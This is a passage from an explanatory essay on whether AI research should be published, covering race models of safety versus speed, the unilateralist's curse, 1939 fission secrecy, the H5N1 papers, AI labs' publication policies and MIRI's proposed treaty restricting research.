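- **No information.** Neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk. The gain *εse*/*µ* equals the loss *ε*/2 when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.
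- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks.
- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities. If the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the other team can win only by setting its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. It would then get about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. It has no reason to try as long as *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is larger than 1.

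The last formula shows why a narrow lead is dangerous. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.5, the leader can maintain complete safety. If it publishes its design and the lead shrinks to 0.2, its safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%.

But publication might also make the teams friendlier. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. Since the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, a publication that halves the lead doesn't reduce safety in the model if it also halves the enmity. Supporters and critics of openness could therefore accept the same model but disagree about whether sharing research builds enough trust between rivals to make up for the smaller lead.

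### When knowing more is dangerous

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 9.7% |

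A race is always safest when the teams don't know how capable they are, because a team that learns it is weak has an added reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues treat this knowledge as an information hazard, though an unusual one because it is about the teams' own abilities.

If each team also learns its rival's capability, the risk of disaster can rise or fall. With only private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means both teams must be weak. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will cut their precautions if neither has much of a lead. That is why public information is about seven times as dangerous as private information in the third row.

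With low enmity, public information is safer. The other team doesn't mind losing very much, so a small lead is enough for the leader to take every precaution. Private information still gives a 39% chance of disaster in the last row, even though the teams hardly care who wins. Their scores are so close together that a team adding a little safety would let many weaker rivals win, and those rivals take fewer precautions. Well-meaning teams can therefore end up in a dangerous race because each fears the others will be careless.

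"Information" here means knowledge of how capable each team is, so these results are about openness on capabilities. Publishing a design changes the capabilities themselves and may bring in new teams. With five teams instead of two, the second row becomes 60%, 67% and 67%. Under private information, more teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

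### Luck, and the loser's mistakes

In the original model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. Their version has a number *m* for how decisive a small lead is, and a team with score *k* beats a team with score *j* with probability *e*^*mk*/(*e*^*mk* + *e*^*mj*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718…

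When luck matters more, cutting corners gains a team less, so the race usually gets safer. In the worked example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m*, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. At that value, a team that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins about 65% of the time. If AGI research depends more on luck than that, telling everyone how capable the teams are would make this race safer.

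Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had only 4, so accurate information might have calmed the race. The 1957 launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik instead revealed a close race, and the United States sped up a satellite program that President Eisenhower had treated as a low priority. These cases fit the model, but they were picked to illustrate it, and either side might have raced for other reasons.

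Another simplification is that only the winner's precautions matter, though a losing team might have an accident before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the more the loser's safety counts, the less safety the teams choose, because each bears the whole burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the no-information case with full enmity, if both teams' precautions count equally, each team chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's count, unless it had some to spare.

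### Helping a laggard catch up

Bostrom's argument assumes that closer races are more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, questions this with a model in which states can either use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Helping it catch up is dangerous in these cases, as Bostrom feared. But if the rivals are bitter enemies and the trailing state is fairly close, it will cut corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls once it catches up.

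Publishing a design might do the most harm among rivals who get on reasonably well, and could even reduce the danger between bitter enemies. Relying on this effect would be reckless, however, because a public design also reaches everyone else.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also supports the worry about the number of competing firms. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. So if publication lets new firms enter, it makes the race more dangerous even when it attracts no new resources.

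Keeping designs secret wouldn't remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates competition for the prize from two other causes of racing, which are impatience and the fact that much of the harm falls on others. A company with no close rival could still move too fast for those reasons.

### Rivals who can make agreements

Each team in the original model chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, whereas real companies can slow down and see whether their rivals follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the firms get ahead of the safety research, a disaster may end both their profits for good.

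Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, they can keep pace with the safety research out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In part of this range, a firm holds back because it knows that speeding up would lead its rival to speed up too.

That threat works only if the rival notices the cheating. Suppose a firm doing safety research advances half as fast as one at full speed, and new models stay secret for six months. A firm that breaks the agreement can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Longer secrecy makes cheating more tempting. In this model, openness about capabilities therefore helps sustain the agreement, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it often makes the race more dangerous.

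*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a different model, in which a firm that stops can't start again and faster news of a stop doesn't always help. If the news travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. But if each firm only moderately trusts the other, slightly faster news can make them less willing to stop, because each would rather wait to see the other stop first. Once news travels fast enough, stopping right away becomes worthwhile again.

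Sharing research can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, a leader shares some of its discoveries in return for the laggard giving up one dangerous kind of technology. A leader that has already published everything has no discoveries left to offer. This is a good argument for a middle course between full openness and secrecy, in which a leader shares with particular rivals on conditions.

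Agreement is also easier when losing isn't so bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the winner's advantage from nothing to everything, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a country either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A company could make losing less bad for its competitors by promising beforehand to share its profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such promises by building on the Armstrong model.

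### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Published advances have probably helped rivals, but it is hard to say by how much. Other companies released reasoning models soon after DeepSeek's R1 paper, but they might have done so without it, since DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI without a comparable paper to work from.

The heads of the leading labs say that competition makes them go faster than they would like. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Amodei publicly called for slowing down in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. These statements are good evidence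 of pressure to hurry, but they don't show that published research caused it, and companies have an interest in blaming their rivals for their own speed.

It is harder to observe whether this pressure cuts safety work, because companies seldom announce which tests they skipped. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had 338 volunteers play a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

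People in the 90% maximum-risk group were not significantly more careful than those in the 60% group, although the researchers had predicted they would be. The opponent's last choice seemed to matter more. In the two fullest analyses, the odds that someone chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, although this was statistically significant in only one of those analyses. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed, so they need confirming.

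If people who fall behind take more risks, publishing a design could make the laggards more cautious and the leader less so. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because nobody in it could publish anything. Its setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risks, as in the earlier model *To regulate or not* (2019). An AGI disaster would hurt everyone, which gives a selfish player less reason to be careful.

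*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to make developers more secretive, and that this secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. If racing does cause secrecy, a study that found secretive labs taking more risks wouldn't show that secrecy caused the risk-taking, since competition could explain both.

### Publishing safety methods alone

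Bostrom's strongest recommendation was to publish safety methods, but even this can backfire in a close race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes "risk compensation", in which builders use a technology more recklessly because it is safer. The Armstrong model can produce the same effect if a safety method spreads.

With public information, a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If somebody then publishes a method that removes a fifth of whatever risk remains and slows nobody down, cutting corners becomes less dangerous for the team behind, so it is more tempted to try. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.55 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster is then 0.8 × 0.45 = 36%, up from 20% without the method.

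A much better method does help. If it removes four-fifths of the remaining risk, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The weaker method would also have helped if only the leader had it, because the team behind would then have more reason to let the leader win. The risk would fall to about 13%.

This is an argument for keeping some safety methods private, but it depends on strong assumptions. The leader has to be certain to win, and its rival has to know how safe the leader is. If a laggard could win through luck, the winner might lack a method that only the leader knows. The calculation also assumes that teams trade as much of the extra safety as they can for speed, whereas real developers might accept the lower risk instead.

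Safety methods can also make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviors was better. They were working on a safety problem, how to give AI goals that nobody knew how to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT, and it became a standard way to train language models. It made the models better at following people's intentions and also much easier to sell. A lab that wanted to publish only safety research couldn't easily have left out the part that made AI more useful, because the same method did both.

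Risk assessments fit better with Navaie's advice to publish evidence about a system but not the means of building it. In May 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Rivals may still learn from such an assessment how capable the hidden models are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh see that as a benefit and suggest that evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and report progress before a model's release. Under the older race model, the same report could make two bitter rivals panic if they hadn't realized how close they were.

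## Who decides whether a result is published

Any group that finds a dangerous result can publish it, even if every other group that has found it wants to keep it secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many groups can each take an action that affects everybody, the group that most overestimates its value tends to act, so such actions happen too often.

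This can happen even when, as in the model, every group wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to underrate an action as to overrate it. The average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the group with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the action is taken.

### Why more groups make more mistakes

Suppose publishing a result has a true value of −1, where a negative value means more harm than good. Each group estimates this value with a random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a group publishes by mistake when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time.

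If each of *n* groups has an independent probability *q* of wrongly deciding to publish a result, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For five groups and a *q* of about 0.16, that chance is about 58%.

| Groups that have the result | Chance of publication if each decides alone | Chance of publication if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
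| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

The chance rises this steeply only if the groups' errors are independent. If all the groups make the same error, the chance stays at 16% however many groups there are, and voting doesn't help.

### Ways to lift the curse

The groups could start by sharing their data and reasoning, which might settle the disagreement. But a group can't discuss a dangerous result without disclosing it to somebody. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

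A group can allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders know that whoever wins an auction has probably overestimated the item's value, so they bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, before publishing, a group can ask what it should believe if everyone else who has the result has decided against publishing. In one version of the model, where good and bad results are equally common, two groups do best if they publish only when their estimates of the result's value are above 0.54, and four groups when theirs are above 1. With four groups, this cuts the chance that a result with a true value of −1 is published from 50% to 9%, while a result with a true value of +1 would still be published 94% of the time.

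The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly stresses that whether the unilateralist's curse affects people depends on how they reason. But to avoid it, a group needs to know roughly how many others have the same result, and AI labs that keep their research secret hide this from one another.

Groups can also keep their own opinions but give up the right to act on them, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or body would work, even an arbitrary one such as letting the tallest person decide. More realistically, groups could follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could choose to publish only if it thinks a majority would vote to publish.

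It isn't obvious who should get a vote. Limiting the vote to groups able to publish leaves out everyone who thought the work was a bad idea and never learned to do it. For AGI, that would exclude many of the people most worried about it, as well as the rest of humanity, who would have to live with the result. But a group that intends to publish regardless of the vote arguably shouldn't have a say in what the others do.

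### When the dissenter is right

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them.

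The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as its main argument against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral acts more readily when they turned out well. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have counted the votes of outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers. Scholars used to defer to authority far too much, so the curse may have done some good by offsetting that deference. Scientists now win prizes for being original and for being first, so the curse may no longer have this benefit.

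The Ellsberg case supports publishing evidence of danger or wrongdoing more than it supports publishing designs. Ellsberg told the public what its government knew about a war and had an obvious interest in hiding. A researcher who reveals that an AGI project has skipped its safety tests is in a similar position. Posting the project's code against everyone else's wishes is a much bigger risk, and the researcher can't take the code back if the others were right.

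### Fission research in 1939

Just before the Second World War, nuclear physicists tried to agree not to publish their results. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructs this from letters and interviews. The episode is useful here even though Hibbard thought nuclear weapons were a poor comparison for AI, because it mainly shows how the physicists decided whether to publish, and it began when nobody knew whether a bomb was possible.

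By January 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions for more than five years. When he asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission research secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

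On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he had told Joliot there should be no publication if fission released neutrons. According to Weart's summary of the letter, Szilard wrote only that perhaps somebody should prevent publication, and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

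The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority, and he asked the journal to wait. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

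At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a second American group supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but agreed to it. Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

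Joliot's group had several reasons for refusing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and wanted to develop nuclear power, for which money would be harder to get if others published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and they expected copies of private papers to reach Germany anyway. They had also probably seen an American press release that wrongly credited another group with their discovery. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, blames the refusal mainly on one American letter to a journal, but Weart's account suggests that the group's other reasons would have been enough.

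On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true number is about 2.5, but their paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear research. The paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

The decision by Joliot's group to publish looks like the unilateralist's curse, since the group that thought best of publication decided for everyone. Only two groups were doing the neutron experiment that March, so the curse can arise with very few actors. But the model leaves out much of what happened. Joliot's group wanted credit and funding as well as the common good, and had poor information about who had agreed to what. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them not to publish.

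It is also hard to say whether publication was a mistake, because it alarmed Britain as well as Germany. In 1940, two physicists working in Britain showed that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had thought.

### How American physicists learned to keep quiet

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard asked a government committee for help with secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists extra for giving up publications they needed for their careers. An admiral who attended one of the committee's meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

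Szilard tried to prevent publication one paper at a time. He withheld his own calculations, which showed that a nuclear reactor had a strong chance of working. Fermi had measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it low enough for a reactor to use carbon to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but the head of their group eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, the easiest material to make a bomb from.

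Fermi's carbon result may have mattered most. German scientists measured carbon themselves later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though the Germans could also have found their mistake on their own. The case suggests that withholding a detail can be worthwhile even when the main idea has been in the newspapers for a year.

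Persuading authors one at a time eventually failed. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two physicists at Berkeley who had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They hadn't noticed any connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then found a better method. He chaired a committee under the National Research Council and asked journal editors to send it every paper on fission before printing. The committee would approve harmless papers and share sensitive ones with only a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and a note thanking the authors. Within weeks the committee controlled all publication on fission in the United States, with no government involvement. The papers on the discovery of plutonium were published after the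 war (APS News, 2024).

This was close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, since one body made decisions that each author used to make alone. It also dealt with some of Joliot's objections, because authors would keep their priority and could see that competitors were following the same rules. But it had advantages that an AI committee wouldn't have. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, whereas an AI researcher can put a paper or a program online without asking an editor. The danger was also much easier to believe in because German troops were overrunning France.

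### What the missing papers gave away

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a secret bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

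Flerov had a personal reason to notice the Americans' silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. The discovery was important, but American physicists didn't respond to it in print. Ptak, a dealer in science books, repeats a Soviet account that this helped convince Soviet scientists that something was going on.

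The missing research was easy to notice. During the war, TIME reported that scientific publications were censoring themselves, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

Flerov's letter may have mattered less than it seems, because spies may already have told Stalin what Flerov had worked out. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence discovered the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports increased the Kremlin's interest in nuclear scientists. Published papers had already given some Soviet scientists the idea of a weapon. In February 1941, Maslov cited recent research, most of it from abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).

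Flerov inferred from the missing papers that a project existed, but he learned nothing from them about carbon or plutonium. A secret project can therefore expect to protect the details even if its silence reveals that it has found something important, much as a warning can create an attention hazard. It would reveal less if it kept publishing harmless papers on the same subject, or if the field had never published much.

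### The bird flu papers

More formal institutions took part in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012, but they became involved late. By then, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, finished their experiments, and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the American advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

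The board could only advise, and nobody had a working system for giving the missing details to researchers who needed them. In January, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. In February, a World Health Organization meeting that included both lead researchers favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March, the American board reviewed revised versions and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, and both papers were published by the end of June.

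Bostrom and colleagues' question about who should vote had practical importance here, because a meeting with many flu experts and a board concerned with biosecurity had first reached different conclusions about the same papers. The split vote also shows that people can disagree even when they have the full manuscript. The delay gave them time to think, but it couldn't undo the experiments or take back what the researchers had already said in public.

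Biologists had handled an earlier case better by pausing before they did the work. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed not to do certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which set rules for continuing. An AI lab deciding whether to publish a finished training method is more like the flu researchers, because the method already exists and can leak.

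### How AI labs decide now

When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this kind of publishing, and sharing safety research to become more important. In 2019 the company released its GPT-2 text generator in stages over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, because it feared misuse.

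OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training method, hardware and data. The company cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. When he defended sharing everything in 2016, one of his reasons was also commercial, that it helped OpenAI hire people.

OpenAI still publishes a lot. The entries from late October and early November 2026 on its *Research* page include a test of how well AI agents handle laboratory data, a system that found and patched 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, and a description of how the company monitors its models for misbehavior. It also publishes mathematical results. None of these entries explains how to train a leading model. The company has mostly kept publishing what its models can do and how it monitors them, and stopped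 publishing the details that would help others build one.

Google DeepMind's motive for tightening its rules is clearer. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, said the changes were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish at all. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google published those papers, which described the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

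Anthropic said in a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It does publish a great deal of safety research. Withholding capability research also protects its business, so readers can't tell from the policy how much the safety reason matters.

### Telling safety from competition

A decision that costs a company money is better evidence of concern about safety than one that saves it money. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which meant giving up sales at least for a while. Staff who told Mills that their strongest models are too unsafe to release are also arguing against their employers' immediate financial interest. But both examples concern selling access to a model,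 whereas keeping a training method secret usually costs a company little and may earn it a lot.

The length of a delay can also indicate its purpose. Open models take about six months to catch up with closed ones in cyberattacks, and currently less than that in general, so DeepMind's six-month embargo is long enough to be commercially useful. A method that is dangerous because careless builders could use it would normally still be dangerous six months later. A short delay helps safety mostly when someone can use the time to fix a flaw or prepare a defence.

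Some former DeepMind researchers said that the company held back work that made its own models look weak, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. An information hazard could justify keeping a rival's security flaw quiet until the rival has fixed it, but it hardly justifies hiding that one's own model performs badly. Google DeepMind has also delayed safety reports. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, covers a complaint about the late report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

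AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to publish little. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026, in Chinese) reports on a study of 317 private AI companies worth more than a billion dollars, led by John Ioannidis of Stanford. More than half of the companies had never led a scientific paper, and only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. One researcher explained that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies gain little from disclosure. Another said that Google patented parts of the transformer but nobody has paid it for them. The study didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies publish much of their work, so it understates how much they publish.

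Companies also want a say in what other people publish about them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people who knew about the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one company might carry its secrets to another. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. The worry about leaks is reasonable, but a different source said that what a lab regards as a trade secret can be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

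Individual employees can also disclose what a company keeps secret. In October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for giving confidential information to outside safety evaluators without following its procedures. The three replied with an open letter, according to 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026). To OpenAI they look like unilateralists, though they probably see themselves as more like Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Giving information to evaluators is still much less drastic than making it public, because the evaluators can consider it before anyone publishes it.

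### Treaties that would limit publication

If each lab decides for itself what to publish, even a lab with very good rules can't keep a result secret when another lab finds it. An international agreement could give the decision to one body. The most detailed proposals for such an agreement come from MIRI, which had kept most of its research private by default since 2018.

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a draft treaty. *Article VIII*, on research, would restrict any improvement to the methods for making leading models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A new international agency would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work, which they would prevent. No country could share banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. In the accompanying notes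 in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the writers say that they aren't policymakers and are offering an example.

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a narrower version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would restrict only research that materially advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and it explicitly permits work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. It keeps the ban on publishing banned research, and suggests that governments could start by restricting publication and funding because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

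The agreement would also forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues argue that these limits aren't enough if research continues, because better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. A single discovery could match years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to about two years of progress.

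The agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) would let its technical body test new models to update the limits. The body could share summaries of the results, but the details would stay secret unless its director decided that releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. That is a very high bar for publishing a safety test, although a detailed report could also show people how to get more out of a model.

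The United States and China would initially control the agreement, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Suppose the body wants to lift the ban on a line of research, and doing so would have a true value of +1. If each country misjudges this 16% of the time, as in the earlier example, there is a 29% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse, in which one party blocks a good action instead of taking a bad one. Either country could also veto a ban that the world needs. The arrangement would therefore favor the rules already in force, which is good only if the original rules are good.

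### Can anyone enforce this, and should they?

Scher and colleagues would have each country create an agency to explain the rules, punish violations, and contain accidental discoveries. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This seems feasible to them because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be hard to find. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher also acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

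Counting researchers will become less useful as AI does more of the research. OpenAI's agents can already complete many research tasks without help. Inspectors can't track these agents through interviews about career changes, as they could human researchers, so they would have to monitor what the computers are doing. The agreement provides for this at large data centers, but Scher and colleagues say it would be harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

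A publication ban is easier to enforce than a research ban in one way, because a paper has to be visible to be useful. But enforcement comes too late if the paper is already online, so a ban would mainly serve to deter people beforehand. It would deter careful researchers and many careless ones, but not someone determined to publish anonymously.

The legal precedents in the United States are also uncertain. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* wanted to publish an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which its staff had pieced together themselves. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an example of unilateral action, because the four governments thought to have the secret had each decided to keep it. The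 American government sued to stop publication but later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. A similar law for AI would cover much more of what ordinary programmers do.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", and that a government could abuse powers to monitor training and track researchers. But they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far greater danger to freedom. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close and the agreement would prevent it. If superintelligence isn't close, or if secret projects continue despite the agreement, people would lose some of their freedom of inquiry and gain little safety.

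The ban could also stop useful safety research. A censor might have banned training AI on human judgements because it made general-purpose systems more capable, and nobody could then have used that method to make them behave better. Scher and colleagues would let researchers ask the technical body which research is banned and request changes to the ban. That helps, but a cautious researcher may avoid the whole subject instead of asking.

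The agreement would still require countries to protect people who report violations or other serious risks of extinction, and a company couldn't use a confidentiality contract to silence them. But the protection covers reports to governments or to the agreement's own bodies. It doesn't cover someone who goes to the newspapers because those bodies ignored the report, which is when a dissenter like Ellsberg would be needed most.
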